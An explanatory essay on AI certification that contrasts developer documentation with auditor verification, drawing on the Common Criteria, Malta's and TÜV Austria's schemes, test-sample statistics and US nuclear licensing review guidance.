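# Certifying AI systems with two sets of guidelines: one for the developer who documents safety, one for the auditor who verifies it

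## What the developer documents and what the auditor verifies

ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. In industries where a failure can kill people, such as aviation or nuclear power, the developer of a system usually documents why it is safe, and an auditor checks that documentation and the evidence for it. An audit authority then grants or refuses the certificate, and in some industries it also does the auditing.

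The developer guideline sets out what the developer must do and document, and the verification guideline sets out what the auditor must check, by what method, and what counts as a pass. In the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, developers and evaluators (the scheme's name for auditors) share five volumes of criteria. Evaluators also have a separate 471-page manual, the *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), which lists the minimum actions they must perform.

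Suppose a company makes a camera system for a metal press. The camera films the area in front of the press, a trained model detects hands in the images, and the system stops the press when a hand comes near. The company must document why a factory can rely on the system, and an auditor must decide whether that documentation is sound.

### Why the developer carries the burden of proof

The burden of proof is usually on the developer to show that the system is safe, not on the auditor to show that it is dangerous. For AI, the *International AI Safety Report*, as quoted in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), has the developer identify hazards, model risk scenarios and evaluate its own mitigations to show that the product stays under a maximum risk set by the regulator.

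This is partly because the camera company knows which images it trained on, which it discarded and which prototypes failed, while an auditor who arrives for two weeks knows none of this. According to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), outside AI auditors often struggle to get such information because firms worry about commercial secrets or have no standard way of storing records for outsiders.

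Because the developer must prove safety, an untested condition counts against the certificate. If the auditor had to prove danger instead, a company that tested very little would have the advantage, since nobody could point to a failed test. The drawback of putting the burden on the developer is that the party with the most to gain from approval selects and writes up the evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this goes wrong inside AI companies: close-knit teams talk themselves out of their doubts, and release dates pressure safety staff to narrow their tests or sign off early.

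An auditor with only the developer guideline could confirm that every required document exists without knowing whether the documents are any good. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, make this point about safety standards for machinery and cars. The auditor can check all the work products under a standard, but the argument for why they show that the system is safe stays implicit. If the standard was written for simple machines, that argument may fail for a complicated one without any visible difference in the paperwork.

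Verification guidelines deal with this by specifying how much judgement each step needs. In the Common Methodology, "check" means to reach a verdict by simple comparison, which requires no expertise, and "examine" means to reach one by expert analysis. An auditor checks that the camera's model number matches the one in the file, and examines whether the company's test approaches resemble the way people really reach into a press. The scheme's companion standard on evaluation methods, ISO/IEC (2022), also has headings for the input required from the developer, the evaluator's competences and the pass/fail criteria. Without shared instructions of this kind, two auditors can reach different verdicts on the same file. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), who have audited hiring software under a New York City law, warn of this inconsistency in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*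 and add that auditors without standard practices may face liability for false assurance.

### The safety case

In many industries, the main document in the developer's file is a safety case, an evidence-based, structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Britain formally introduced the safety case for its nuclear industry in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Safety cases suit regulators who set a goal and leave the developer to argue how a particular design meets it, rather than giving a fixed list of design rules.

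One common layout divides the safety case into claims, arguments and evidence, as *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system. Evidence is the data, test results or simulations that establish facts. An argument is the reasoning that connects those facts to the claim. For the press, a first version might read as follows.

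- **Claim:** in normal factory lighting, the system stops the press before a hand reaches it, and misses fewer than one approach in 1,000. (This is a lenient figure, chosen to keep the arithmetic small.)
- **Evidence:** 3,000 test approaches without a miss, which is just enough to support that rate with 95 per cent confidence.
- **Argument:** the test approaches resemble the ones workers make on the factory floor, so the result will carry over.

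The argument connecting a test result to a safety claim is easy to leave out, because the result looks so much like the claim. Feakins and colleagues found this gap in a published template for AI cyber risk, which put evidence directly under the claim that a system posed no risk of novel cyberattack, with no argument linking the two. Writing the argument down exposes its assumptions. For example, Adler and Klaes describe a worker detector that uses an infrared camera. It works only if body heat shows through the worker's clothes, so the manufacturer may have to restrict what workers wear.

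Critics inside the safety profession use the term "paper safety" for a failure in which a company writes its safety case at the end, to confirm a decision it has already made. Feakins and colleagues think safety cases for advanced AI risk this because most argue only that tests at release found nothing wrong. By comparison, they say, an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and the fact that test planes did not crash is one part of the safety case. They want developers to start the safety case at the design stage and maintain it until the system goes out of service. The camera company would then ask what hands look like in this factory before collecting training images.

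### From published requirements to surveillance

The loop begins when the authority publishes its requirements, including acceptance criteria, the thresholds that the evidence must meet. Lam and colleagues ask that these criteria let an auditor form an unambiguous opinion from evidence the auditor can obtain. Requiring the system to react when a hand is "near" the press is too vague for that, so the requirement should give a distance. Suppose the press takes 0.2 seconds to stop and a fast hand moves at 2 metres per second. The hand travels 40 centimetres while the press is stopping, so the requirement might be that the system reacts when the hand is 50 centimetres away.

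After the developer submits its file, the auditor first checks whether every required document is present, each claim has evidence attached, and the software versions match across documents. This completeness check is clerical and saves expert time, because the auditor can send back an incomplete file without judging its content.

In the procedure of Lam and colleagues, the auditor then reviews the substance of the documents, asks for more documents or interviews where they fall short, and forms a preliminary opinion. Next, the auditor tests whether the evidence is true, for instance by watching the developer's staff repeat a calculation. The auditor records any gap or error as a finding, which the developer must answer. Evaluators under the Common Criteria write an "observation report" for this purpose, to request a clarification or identify a problem.

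At the press, the auditor watches the recordings and asks how many of the 3,000 approaches show a gloved hand. None do, although the factory's workers wear grey gloves, close to the colour of the press. The developer then runs 500 approaches with grey gloves, and the system misses 14.

The developer could retrain the model on pictures of gloves, but it would then have to repeat the 3,000 clean trials, because they tested the old model. It decides to keep the model and have the factory switch to orange gloves. The developer runs 3,000 approaches with the new gloves, records no misses, and revises the claim to cover "bare hands and hands in the specified orange gloves". The operating manual now forbids any other gloves. The auditor examines the new trials, asks how the factory will enforce the glove rule, and closes the finding once the answer is satisfactory. The submission, the auditor's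 questions and the developer's reply make up one review round, and a file may go through several.

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the standard vocabulary of the field, has separate terms for the final steps, which are the review of the results, the decision, and the attestation, or issuing of the statement. This separation matters in practice when different bodies review and decide, as in the Maltese scheme described in *A Pragmatic Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2021), where an approved auditor reports and the authority decides. The certificate also has a scope, which for the press would specify one camera, one software version, a range of lighting and the permitted gloves.

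Repeated checks, called surveillance, then keep the certificate valid. The factory might send in its log of stops each year, and the developer would have to report any change to the camera or the model. The issuing body can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the system no longer meets the requirements.

### Audit, certification, accreditation and self-assessment

People often confuse audits with certification, and the difference determines how much a statement of safety is worth. In an audit, someone gathers information about a system and evaluates it objectively against requirements fixed in advance. The developer can fail. Certification is the formal statement that may follow a successful audit. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, only a third party can make that statement, meaning a body that is independent of the provider and has no interest in the system as a user.

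In a self-assessment, the developer alone checks and declares that its system meets the requirements. ISO/IEC count a consultant's work as the developer's own if the consultant acts on the developer's behalf and under its control, so hiring such a consultant does not turn a self-assessment into a third-party audit.

Accreditation is formal confirmation that an auditing body is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of assessment. ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone, so a company that advertises itself as "certified by ISO" is mistaken. Accreditation is not compulsory everywhere, and a certification body without it may still be reputable. Accreditation for AI is new. The UK government concluded in September 2025 that the AI assurance market was not mature enough to benefit fully from accrediting firms, and chose to work first towards a profession with its own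 code of ethics and skills framework. Meanwhile, UKAS, the British accreditation body, was accrediting firms to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI.

That standard covers the company's process. The camera company could have a certified management system, with trained staff, good records of its data and regular risk reviews, and its product could still miss grey gloves. The 3,000 trials test the product but give little assurance that the company will take the same care over its next version, so auditors have reason to want both kinds of check. The New York law explicitly requires only a statistical analysis of bias, but when Lam and colleagues drew up criteria for it, they added governance and risk assessment because they did not trust the numbers without knowing how the company had arrived at them.

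An auditor can test the press directly, by putting a dummy hand in front of it, or inspect the developer's trials. Lam and colleagues think direct testing may guard better against rubber-stamping, but they built their procedure on inspection, partly because it is more efficient and partly because auditors who run the tests themselves may be too involved to judge them impartially. For the press, a sensible auditor would probably inspect most of the trials and repeat a few dozen without warning.

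### What is hard about AI

An older guard for the press would be a light barrier, which stops the machine when something interrupts its beam. An engineer can read the barrier's circuit and predict what it will do, but a learned model has no such circuit. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (Brajovic, Wagner and colleagues, 2023) traces the difficulty to the difference between logic that a person writes and behaviour that a model learns from data, and concludes that certifiers must verify whether the data are representative as well as whether the model works. Nobody at the camera company wrote a rule about gloves, so nobody could have found the fault by reading the rules. Complete requirements are hard to write for a similar reason, since they would also have to cover bandages, tattoos, a hand under a rag, and whatever else the engineers have not thought of. The model may also change after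 approval. Lee and colleagues note that many AI applications depend on models that an outside supplier maintains and can update without notice, so the system's owner cannot freeze the version that the auditor approved. Brundage and colleagues (2026) estimate that an audit conclusion about an advanced AI system can become misleading within days or weeks.

Error rates are a separate problem. Standards for safety electronics grade a safety function by how reliably it must work, and at the strictest grade it may fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 demands. Adler and Klaes put the misclassification rate of learned models on common tasks at between one in 10 and one in 1,000. The two rates are not directly comparable, since a camera takes many pictures of one approaching hand. But the extra pictures help less when the cause of an error, such as a grey glove, is present in all of them.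 Adler and Klaes doubt that adding AI to the existing tables of required measures would solve the problem, and propose that developers argue each system's safety individually in an assurance case, the general form of the safety case.

### The proposals of 2020

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a report by researchers from AI companies, universities and research institutes, made an early and detailed case for AI developers to submit to this kind of checking. Dozens of AI organisations had published ethics principles by then, but outsiders had no good way to tell whether a company kept to its own. The report proposed that developers make verifiable claims, which are falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can assess with evidence and arguments. The camera company's claim of one miss in 1,000 qualifies, unlike a statement such as "We take safety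 seriously".

Two of the ten recommendations directly concern the division between developer and auditor. One was to create a task force on how to conduct and fund third-party audits of AI. The report conceded that no established techniques existed for such audits, and suggested borrowing the use of claims, arguments and evidence from older industries. The other was for standards bodies to develop audit trail requirements for safety-critical AI. An audit trail is a traceable log of the steps in a system's operation, and potentially in its design and testing. A flight data recorder is a familiar example. For the press, an audit trail would link each trial to a software version, so that the auditor could confirm that the model on the factory floor is the one the company tested.

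Progress since then has been uneven. In their 2026 report, Brundage and colleagues still describe the standards for working with outside assessors as being at an early stage. When AI developers share non-public information with an assessor, they usually do so under individually negotiated contracts, and they can substantially influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and whether it is published.

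## Early AI certificates in Malta and Austria

Malta launched a certification programme for AI in 2019, which its technology regulator described as the world's first national programme of its kind. A 2018 law created the regulator, the Malta Digital Innovation Authority (MDIA), which at first dealt with blockchain software. Also in 2019, TÜV Austria, a private testing and certification company, started work on its own scheme with machine learning researchers at Johannes Kepler University Linz. Both bodies wrote one document for the developer and another for the auditor. The MDIA put both of its documents on its website, while TÜV Austria keeps the auditor's document, which is the fuller of its two, private.

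### Malta's guidelines for applicants and auditors

MDIA's *AI Innovative Technology Arrangement Guidelines* (2019) are for the applicant, the company that wants a certificate. In Maltese law, an "innovative technology arrangement" (ITA) is software that the authority may certify. MDIA's *AI ITA SA Control Objectives* (2019) are for the systems auditor, an outside firm that inspects the system. The authority had divided its guidance this way before it turned to AI. A consultation notice from MDIA (2018) lists one chapter of guidelines for systems auditors and another for technology arrangements.

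*A Pragmatic Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence* gives the fullest description of the scheme. The authority's chairman and its first chief executive are among its authors, so the paper is a good source for the rules but hardly a neutral one on their merits.

The applicant's main document is a blueprint, which describes what the system does, how it works and how the applicant runs it. It must also disclose the AI techniques used, the system's limits, how the applicant tests it, and the measures against risks such as discriminatory patterns in the data. Some of this, including the accuracy users can expect, must be written for them in non-technical English. If the certified system later behaves differently from the English description, the description prevails in law, so an applicant who exaggerates risks legal consequences as well as failing the audit.

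The authority also expects some safeguards in the system itself. A "harness" monitors inputs and outputs and reacts when they leave the boundaries stated in the blueprint. For the press camera, a harness might stop the press whenever the image goes dark. An applicant may omit the harness but must justify the omission and explain how it will contain the system instead. A separate "forensic node" records inputs and outputs in real time so that auditors can inspect them later. The applicant must also appoint a technical administrator, a service provider who can halt the system or restore an earlier model if the authority or a court requires it.

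The authority first reviews the application documents and carries out due diligence on the applicant. It then issues a letter of intent, which the applicant needs before appointing an auditor. The applicant chooses a firm from those the authority has approved, and the authority confirms that the firm has the right skills for the system. The auditor must be independent of the system and its operator, and its team must cover IT auditing, cybersecurity and AI.

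Most of the audit is a code review, in which the auditor compares the software with the blueprint. The auditor also looks at how the applicant develops and operates the system. The framework proposes 63 controls for testing principles such as fairness and the prevention of harm, and the applicant must explain in the blueprint why any control does not apply. The auditor works under ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance on non-financial matters, and sends a report to the authority. The authority reviews the report and decides whether to issue the certificate.

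This order lets the authority turn away a poor blueprint before the applicant commissions an audit. The scheme's designers acknowledge a weakness in the control objectives, which define what the auditor must check but not how. They left the method to the auditor's judgement so that the scheme could cover many kinds of software. Without minimum actions like those in the Common Criteria, two Maltese auditors could test the same control with very different rigour.

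The scheme has two types of audit. A Type 1 audit usually comes with the first application and examines whether the system works as the blueprint describes. A Type 2 audit comes later and uses live data from a period of operation. BDO Malta, an accounting firm the authority approved for both types, says the Type 2 audit also checks whether controls worked in practice over that period. For the press, a Type 1 auditor would compare the code and trial records with the blueprint, and a Type 2 auditor would review the past year's stops logged in the forensic node. Certified systems need a follow-up audit after every material change and a renewal every two years.

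### How much Malta used its scheme

Certification was voluntary unless another authority required it. Malta's financial regulator required MDIA audits of cryptocurrency operations, and its health authority required one for the national COVID-19 tracing app. The 2021 paper by MDIA officials mentions no other uses and gives no number for AI certificates. The two examples show that other regulators were willing to rely on the approved auditors, but they provide little information about the AI guidelines because neither a cryptocurrency business nor a tracing app necessarily contains AI.

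Auditors were available, and MDIA at one point announced that it had approved its fifth systems auditor, a firm called Fact Technologies. Demand from AI developers is harder to establish, and their incentives were weak. In *Malta at the forefront of technology certification*, an MDIA representative named Brincat told Malta Business Weekly that there were no fines because certification was voluntary, but that the authority might issue them once the EU made such rules mandatory.

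The scheme has since changed, though its exact status is unclear. According to the OECD's *Global AI Initiative Database*, the MDIA reviewed it and put a new, risk-based Technology Assurance Assessment Framework out for consultation. In 2022 the MDIA also issued guidelines for a "technology assurance sandbox". A legal survey, Mondaq's *Chambers Global Practice Guide Artificial Intelligence 2025* (2025), describes the 2019 programme in the past tense and compares it to the EU's AI Act. The MDIA's website still has a register of systems auditors, from which a company may engage any firm, so the auditors' side of the scheme has probably lasted better than the AI certificate.

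### TÜV Austria's requirements catalogue and audit catalogue

TÜV Austria writes its own criteria, carries out the audits and issues the certificates. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021) presented the first version of the scheme. It covered only low-risk applications of supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labelled with the right answer.

The scheme ranks applications by the worst harm they could cause, on four "criticality levels". At level 1 nobody can come to harm, and at level 2 any injury is limited and not permanent. Level 3 includes death and lifelong disability, and level 4 includes the same harms to many people. The 2021 catalogue covered only levels 1 and 2. The press camera would have been out of scope, because a press can crush a hand. Winter and colleagues chose to begin with low-risk systems and extend the catalogue to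 higher levels later. This is sensible for a new method, but it means the scheme started with the systems for which a wrong certificate would do the least harm.

The developer receives a requirements catalogue, which explains the purpose and objective of each subject the auditors will cover. The auditors use a fuller audit catalogue of about 200 requirements, which adds proof requirements and notes that stay private. Winter and colleagues published one part, on choosing and testing the model, without the auditors' notes. One entry requires the developer to use a separate test set and to measure performance on it after development has finished. The auditor needs proof that the test data represent the application, that nobody used them during development, and that the result meets the minimum performance. This entry is marked critical, so a developer who fails it cannot get the certificate.

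Another entry requires the developer to show that machine learning is necessary. The press company would have to explain why a light barrier would not be enough.

The process starts with a gap analysis. The developer goes through the requirements catalogue to find anything it has not considered, documented or proved, so that it can deal with problems early. At a kick-off meeting, the developer and the auditors agree on the exact scope of the certificate. The auditors then review the documents, interview the people responsible for each process, and carry out a technical inspection of test reports, measurement results, meeting logs and similar records.

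The auditors give their results in a written report and an oral presentation. The report covers every point they checked, including those the developer passed, and classifies each failure as substantial or non-substantial. It also explains how the auditors checked each subject. If the audit succeeds, the certificate lasts three years, with a monitoring audit every year or after a major change. The developer may not alter the certified model. Even a small update needs a follow-up audit, usually shorter than the original.

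Winter and colleagues write that checking that a process exists is often more constructive than verifying that it is correct. This is risky for a safety audit, since a sound process can still produce an unsafe system. Their catalogue is stricter than this about test data, and the mistakes that TÜV Austria later reported suggest that this strictness is necessary.

### Mistakes that the auditors found

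*Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025), written after several years of audits, describes the current version of the scheme and lists typical mistakes. It does not give the number of audits behind each mistake, so the list does not show how common each one is.

Much of their discussion concerns data leakage, which occurs when a model gets information during training that it will not have in use, or when test data influence its development. This makes the test score too high. One mistake the auditors encountered was splitting images from a single video sequence between the training and test data. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, so the model had in effect been trained on its test data. Another was cleaning and rescaling the whole dataset before splitting it, which lets statistics from the test data into the training data.

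A well-known study on detecting pneumonia shows how easily this happens. Its first version split 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients at random, so many patients had X-rays on both sides of the split, and the model could recognise the patient instead of the disease. When the researchers later kept all of each patient's X-rays on one side, performance fell. Winter and colleagues had earlier described an even starker case, in which a team in a competition to classify marine animal calls reached almost 100 per cent accuracy from the lengths, time stamps and order of the audio files.

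An auditor can look for leakage by training a model on one feature at a time. If a single feature, such as file length, predicts the answer almost perfectly, something is probably wrong. This test works best for data in tables. Winter and colleagues admitted that their check for bad splits was only qualitative, because real datasets are often too large for an auditor to spot a bad split easily.

The other common fault was a poor definition of the application domain, the range of situations in which the system is supposed to work. Some developers trained and tested only on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland but planned to sell across Europe. Others used filters to imitate images from certain operating conditions, so they never tested the model under the real conditions. The press company made a similar mistake when it left gloves out of its first trials.

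Schweighofer and colleagues also found test sets that were too small, developers who concentrated on cases that went well, and developers who ignored systematic failures because the overall score looked good enough.

### Testing against a defined application domain

The scheme addresses these problems through what Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) call functional trustworthiness in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*. One of the three works for TÜV Austria, and they wrote the paper partly to criticise the draft EU AI Act, which in their view demanded extensive documentation without any testable level of quality. They ask developers for a precise definition of the application domain, a minimum performance, and a statistical test on samples drawn independently from that domain.

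The definition has to cover the intended use, the technical conditions for the inputs, such as camera resolution, and a procedure for drawing samples. Schweighofer and colleagues show why the sampling procedure matters with a system that looks for scratches on painted metal parts. Suppose 80 per cent of the parts are blue and the rest are red. If the auditor samples parts at random, a system can score 80 per cent by getting every blue part right and every red part wrong. If the auditor takes equal numbers of each colour, the same score means that the system gets at least 60 per cent of the red parts right, so readers need to know how the parts were sampled to interpret the score.

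Because the definition is in words, people will interpret it a little differently. They may disagree, for example, about whether a hand inside a long sleeve counts as a "hand" for the press. Schweighofer and colleagues borrow a standard from product liability law and interpret the definition as an average informed user would. Auditors can use this standard to settle disputes, though it isn't precise.

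The minimum performance should come from an analysis of the risks. Suppose workers reach towards the press by mistake 20 times a year, and one miss in 50 years is acceptable. The acceptance criterion for the model is then one miss in 1,000 approaches. Nessler and colleagues stress that the developer should set such targets during development, since they determine what the model has to achieve.

The third element, the test, needs samples that nobody used to build the model. Nessler and colleagues say that information about these samples must not reach the training process, either through the data or through what the engineers know, and that the samples should be drawn after training. They would let the developer add artificial or unusual examples to the training data, because in their view only a test of the finished model can show whether it works, and they call rules that require representative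 training data "at best futile". Brajovic and colleagues, by contrast, want certifiers to verify the data as well as the model. TÜV Austria's catalogue is closer to this view, since its auditors examine how the developer collected and analysed its data. This seems wise, because an auditor who never looks at the training data is unlikely to notice if test images have leaked into it.

### How many samples a test needs

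Suppose a system must have an error rate below 1 per cent, and the auditor will pass it only if it makes no errors on the test. If the true error rate is *p* and the samples are independent, the chance of *n* correct results in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a system with an error rate of exactly 1 per cent, this chance is just over 5 per cent with 298 samples (0.99²⁹⁸) and just below 5 per cent with 299. So 299 error-free samples support the claim, at 95 per cent confidence, that the error rate is below 1 per cent.

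For a limit of 0.1 per cent, the same calculation gives 2,995 samples, since 0.999²⁹⁹⁵ is just under 5 per cent. Dividing three by the permitted error rate gives roughly the same number. Lowering the limit tenfold therefore takes about ten times as many samples, so a limit of one error in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

The 95 per cent means that a system at or above the limit would pass the test at most 5 per cent of the time. It does not mean that a system which passed has a 95 per cent chance of being good enough, because that chance also depends on how good such systems usually are.

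A test that allows no errors can also fail good systems. A system with a true error rate of 0.1 per cent, a tenth of the limit, still has about a 26 per cent chance of making at least one error in 299 samples. The auditor can reduce this risk by using a larger test and allowing some errors. If one error is allowed, the test needs 473 samples for the same confidence.

Schweighofer and colleagues give an example with a required accuracy of 90 per cent and a measured accuracy of 94 per cent. If the system gets 94 out of 100 cases right, the result is not convincing, because a system with a true accuracy of exactly 90 per cent would do at least that well about 12 per cent of the time. If it gets 188 out of 200 right, that probability falls to about 3 per cent and the system passes. A certificate that stated only the 94 per cent would not distinguish the two cases.

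All of this assumes independent samples. Taking 299 frames from one video of one hand does not give 299 independent samples, because if the model misses the hand in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next.

The method also has limits that a bigger sample cannot remove. Random samples from normal use do not represent an attacker who searches for inputs that fool the model. For chatbots, Nessler and colleagues say that an auditor can test the answers to typical first prompts, but the result does not predict what a determined user could eventually get the system to produce. The result also stops applying when the domain changes, for instance when the factory buys new gloves, which is one reason yearly monitoring is necessary.

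### What repeated review rounds do to the test

Certification usually allows the developer to try again after a failure. This is reasonable, because a good system often fails a strict test by bad luck, but it makes a pass weaker evidence that the system meets the limit. A system exactly at the limit has a 5 per cent chance of passing one test. Over five fresh tests, its chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. Over ten, it is about 40 per cent.

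The same figures apply if the developer changes the model between rounds without improving it. If the changes improve the model, its chance of passing rightly rises. The auditor sees only the pass, so cannot tell whether the model improved or passed by chance.

Retesting on fresh samples mostly helps systems whose error rate is near the limit. A system with an error rate of 2 per cent, twice what the criterion allows, has about a 0.24 per cent chance of passing a 299-sample test, and only about a 1.2 per cent chance of passing at least one of five such tests. Repeated testing therefore makes the certificate weaker but not worthless.

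Schweighofer and colleagues discuss the Bonferroni correction, a standard adjustment for cases where an auditor runs several tests. The auditor divides the permitted 5 per cent chance of passing a borderline system by the number of tests. If the developer may have five attempts, each has to meet a 1 per cent level, which takes 459 error-free samples instead of 299. The total chance that a borderline system passes then stays just under 5 per cent. The auditor and the developer have to agree on the number of attempts in advance, and the auditor has to count all of them, including any that the developer describes as rehearsals. Readers of the certificate also need to know about the earlier attempts, not just the final, successful one.

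Reusing the same test data is much worse. A system with a true error rate of 3 per cent will make about nine errors on 299 samples. If the auditor hands over those nine images, the developer adds them to the training data, and the model learns them, it may then make no errors on the same 299 samples, although it still fails on almost 3 per cent of new images. With fresh samples, the original system would have had about one chance in 9,000 of passing.

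Withholding the images helps only partly, because a developer who learns just the score can still try several versions of the model and keep whichever does best on that particular set. Nessler and colleagues therefore reject any fixed official test set for certification, however carefully assembled. Once passing it is worth money, nobody can rule out that information about it will leak into training. Fixed sets are useful in research for comparing methods under equal conditions, but a certificate concerns how one model will perform in the real world.

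This is difficult for the auditor, because a finding has to be specific enough for the developer to act on. The auditor of the press could report that the system misses grey gloves, and even hand over the images, as long as the next test uses new ones. This adds the cost of collecting new samples for every round. Nessler and colleagues think that a large effort is unavoidable in many applications. They allow some savings, such as partly synthetic samples or extra samples from critical situations, if the developer can justify them mathematically.

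### Whether to publish the auditor's criteria

Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025), in *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, tried to certify an existing AI system as outsiders. They chose part of an art installation called RIOT, a film that changes according to the viewer's facial expression. A small open-source model classifies the face in a webcam image as showing anger, fear, calm or surprise. (*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) also takes facial emotion recognition as its example, for self-assessment.)

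Autischer and colleagues could not use TÜV Austria's catalogue because it was not fully published, so they worked mainly with the *AI Assessment Catalogue* of Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, which anyone can read. It begins with a profile of the system, and the auditor then decides which of six areas, such as fairness and data protection, need a closer look. They examined reliability and fairness. They concluded that the system could be certified for reliability with better testing and documentation, but not for fairness, because its developers had no fairness metrics and had not properly analysed possible bias.

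The public catalogue was thorough but slow to use, and several of its questions were nearly identical. It relied on documents and never required the auditor to examine the code. It also gave little guidance on how to answer its questions, and Autischer and colleagues thought a more technical catalogue like TÜV Austria's could help. The proof requirements and notes in TÜV Austria's private document are probably the kind of guidance the public catalogue lacked.

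Their trial also had no review rounds. The developers had moved on years before. The lead developer answered questions, but nobody could fill the gaps in the documents or change the system, so Autischer and colleagues could only decide whether it was certifiable as it stood. This makes the trial a limited test of the Fraunhofer catalogue, which might seem less cumbersome to a company with its own engineers available. The trial is good evidence about access, because three researchers wanted to apply TÜV Austria's criteria and were unable to.

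The argument for secrecy is that developers who know exactly what the auditor will look for can prepare the right paperwork without improving the system. Winter and colleagues describe the auditors' notes as confidential but do not make this argument. A commercial motive is also possible, since a detailed catalogue is valuable to a company that sells audits. But secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether the criteria are strict enough, other auditors from applying them, and customers from finding out what a developer had to prove to get a system certified. Developers also have to guess some of what they will need to show, which may lead to extra rounds of review.

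The sampling calculations suggest that an auditor would do better to publish its criteria, methods and pass marks, and keep secret only which samples it will test, which records it will inspect and which staff it will interview. A developer gains no unfair advantage from knowing that the auditor will draw 299 samples from a stated domain and accept no errors, because the only dependable way to prepare is to build a system that works across the domain. Knowing the auditor's selections in advance would ruin the audit. Nuclear regulators already publish the guidance that their reviewers follow.

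TÜV Austria has moved some way in this direction. When TÜV Austria (2025) released the newer white paper, the head of its AI joint venture described the scheme as a basis for "transparent and reproducible certification". The paper explains the statistical method in detail and gives an overview of 13 groups of requirements, with typical mistakes for each. Schweighofer and colleagues suggest that other assessment bodies could use the approach, but an overview of the requirements is not enough to repeat an audit. They also say that the certificate states that a system meets TÜV Austria's own requirements, and that it is neither part of an accredited scheme nor the official assessment under the AI Act.

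TÜV Austria also advertises help with preparing for certification under its own scheme. If the people who prepare clients can read the private catalogue, those clients could learn things about the audit that other developers cannot. Publishing the criteria would remove that advantage.

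## Nuclear licensing: paired guidance for applicant and reviewer

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian nuclear power plants. Its own engineers review the applications, so it is both auditor and audit authority. Unlike TÜV Austria, it publishes its instructions for both applicants and reviewers. Companies that want to build a reactor use *Applications for Nuclear Power Plants* (2018), known as Regulatory Guide 1.206. Reviewers use the *Standard Review Plan* (2018), known as NUREG-0800, which was first issued in 1975 and is mainly meant to keep the quality of reviews uniform.

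The applicant's main document is a safety analysis report, which describes the plant and analyses how it would behave in normal operation and in accidents. The review plan follows the report's standard numbering, so Section 12.2 of the plan explains how to review Section 12.2 of the report.

### One section from both sides

Section 12.2 covers sources of radiation, including radioactive material in the air that workers breathe. The two sides have these instructions for it.

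| | Applicant | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Federal regulation, 10 CFR 52.79(a)(3) | Standard Review Plan, Section 12.2 |
| Content | Describe the kinds and quantities of radioactive material expected in operation, and how the plant will keep releases and exposures within legal limits | Look for a table of calculated concentrations in air, one radioactive substance at a time, for areas where staff normally work, plus the models and parameters behind the figures |
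| Legal force | Binding | Not binding, but the applicant must justify differences |

The reviewer's column is much more specific. An applicant who read only the regulation might describe the airborne material in general terms and leave out the table.

The last row matters most in practice. Compliance with the review plan is voluntary, because the plan describes only one acceptable way of meeting the regulations. But under a rule that the Commission approved in 1982, applicants must identify every difference between their design or methods and the plan's acceptance criteria, and explain why the alternative still complies. They must use the edition in force six months before the NRC formally accepts the application. Departing from the plan therefore takes extra work and invites questions, which gives applicants a strong reason to follow the reviewer's document as if it were written for them.

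### Why the NRC shortened the applicant's guide

The 2007 edition of Regulatory Guide 1.206 also described the technical content of the safety analysis report, section by section. For Section 12.2, the guide and the review plan called for the same table of airborne concentrations. The NRC removed these descriptions from the guide in 2018 because of "substantial overlap" between the two documents. The guide now covers the format of an application and the steps of the process.

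When the same technical instructions are kept in two places, the agency may revise one and forget the other. After issuing four licences in 2012, the NRC's office for new reactors recommended updating the review plan every year, which would have increased this risk.

The agency kept two sets of guidelines, but the reviewer's set became the main one for technical content. The agency had planned, in a draft of the new guide, to move the applicant's technical guidance into the review plan through an interim document. In the NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide (DG)-1325*, the staff backed away from this plan and promised a separate document, useful to both applicants and staff, by the 2019 fiscal year. The final guide says that the NRC does not expect to put applicant guidance directly into the review plan.

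### The acceptance check

NRC staff first decide, within 60 days, whether an application is good enough to review. They check that it is complete and technically sufficient, meaning detailed enough for them to finish the review on a predictable schedule. *Acceptance Review Process* (2014), the NRC's instruction to staff for this step, gives the normal schedule as 42 months for certifying a reactor design and 30 months for a combined licence, which lets a company build and operate a plant. The 2014 version requires enough information to "conduct" the review, whereas earlier versions required only enough to "begin" it.

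The staff classify technical gaps as minor or significant deficiencies. A deficiency is minor if a reasonable round of questions can fix it, for instance when the applicant has the information but left it out. It is significant if it prevents the staff from judging the design against the acceptance criteria or from keeping to the schedule, for instance when the applicant never performed an analysis critical to understanding a safety system. The company with the press camera would have a minor deficiency if it forgot to attach its trial records, and a significant one if it had never run any trials.

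The NRC can then accept the application, reject it, or accept it on condition that the applicant supplies specific information. Regulatory Guide 1.206 gives applicants the same definitions and outcomes, and refers them to the staff's instruction for details. Applicants can also ask the staff to look at a draft before they submit it. This matters because the formal review begins with a finished application, whereas the staged reviews of aircraft software start while engineers are still planning.

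### What a reviewer may ask

During the detailed review, NRC staff send the applicant requests for additional information. These are the NRC's nearest equivalent to findings, although a request does not always mean something is wrong. A reviewer may just want the inputs to a calculation so they can repeat it independently. The NRC may deny the application if the applicant does not reply within 30 days or another agreed period.

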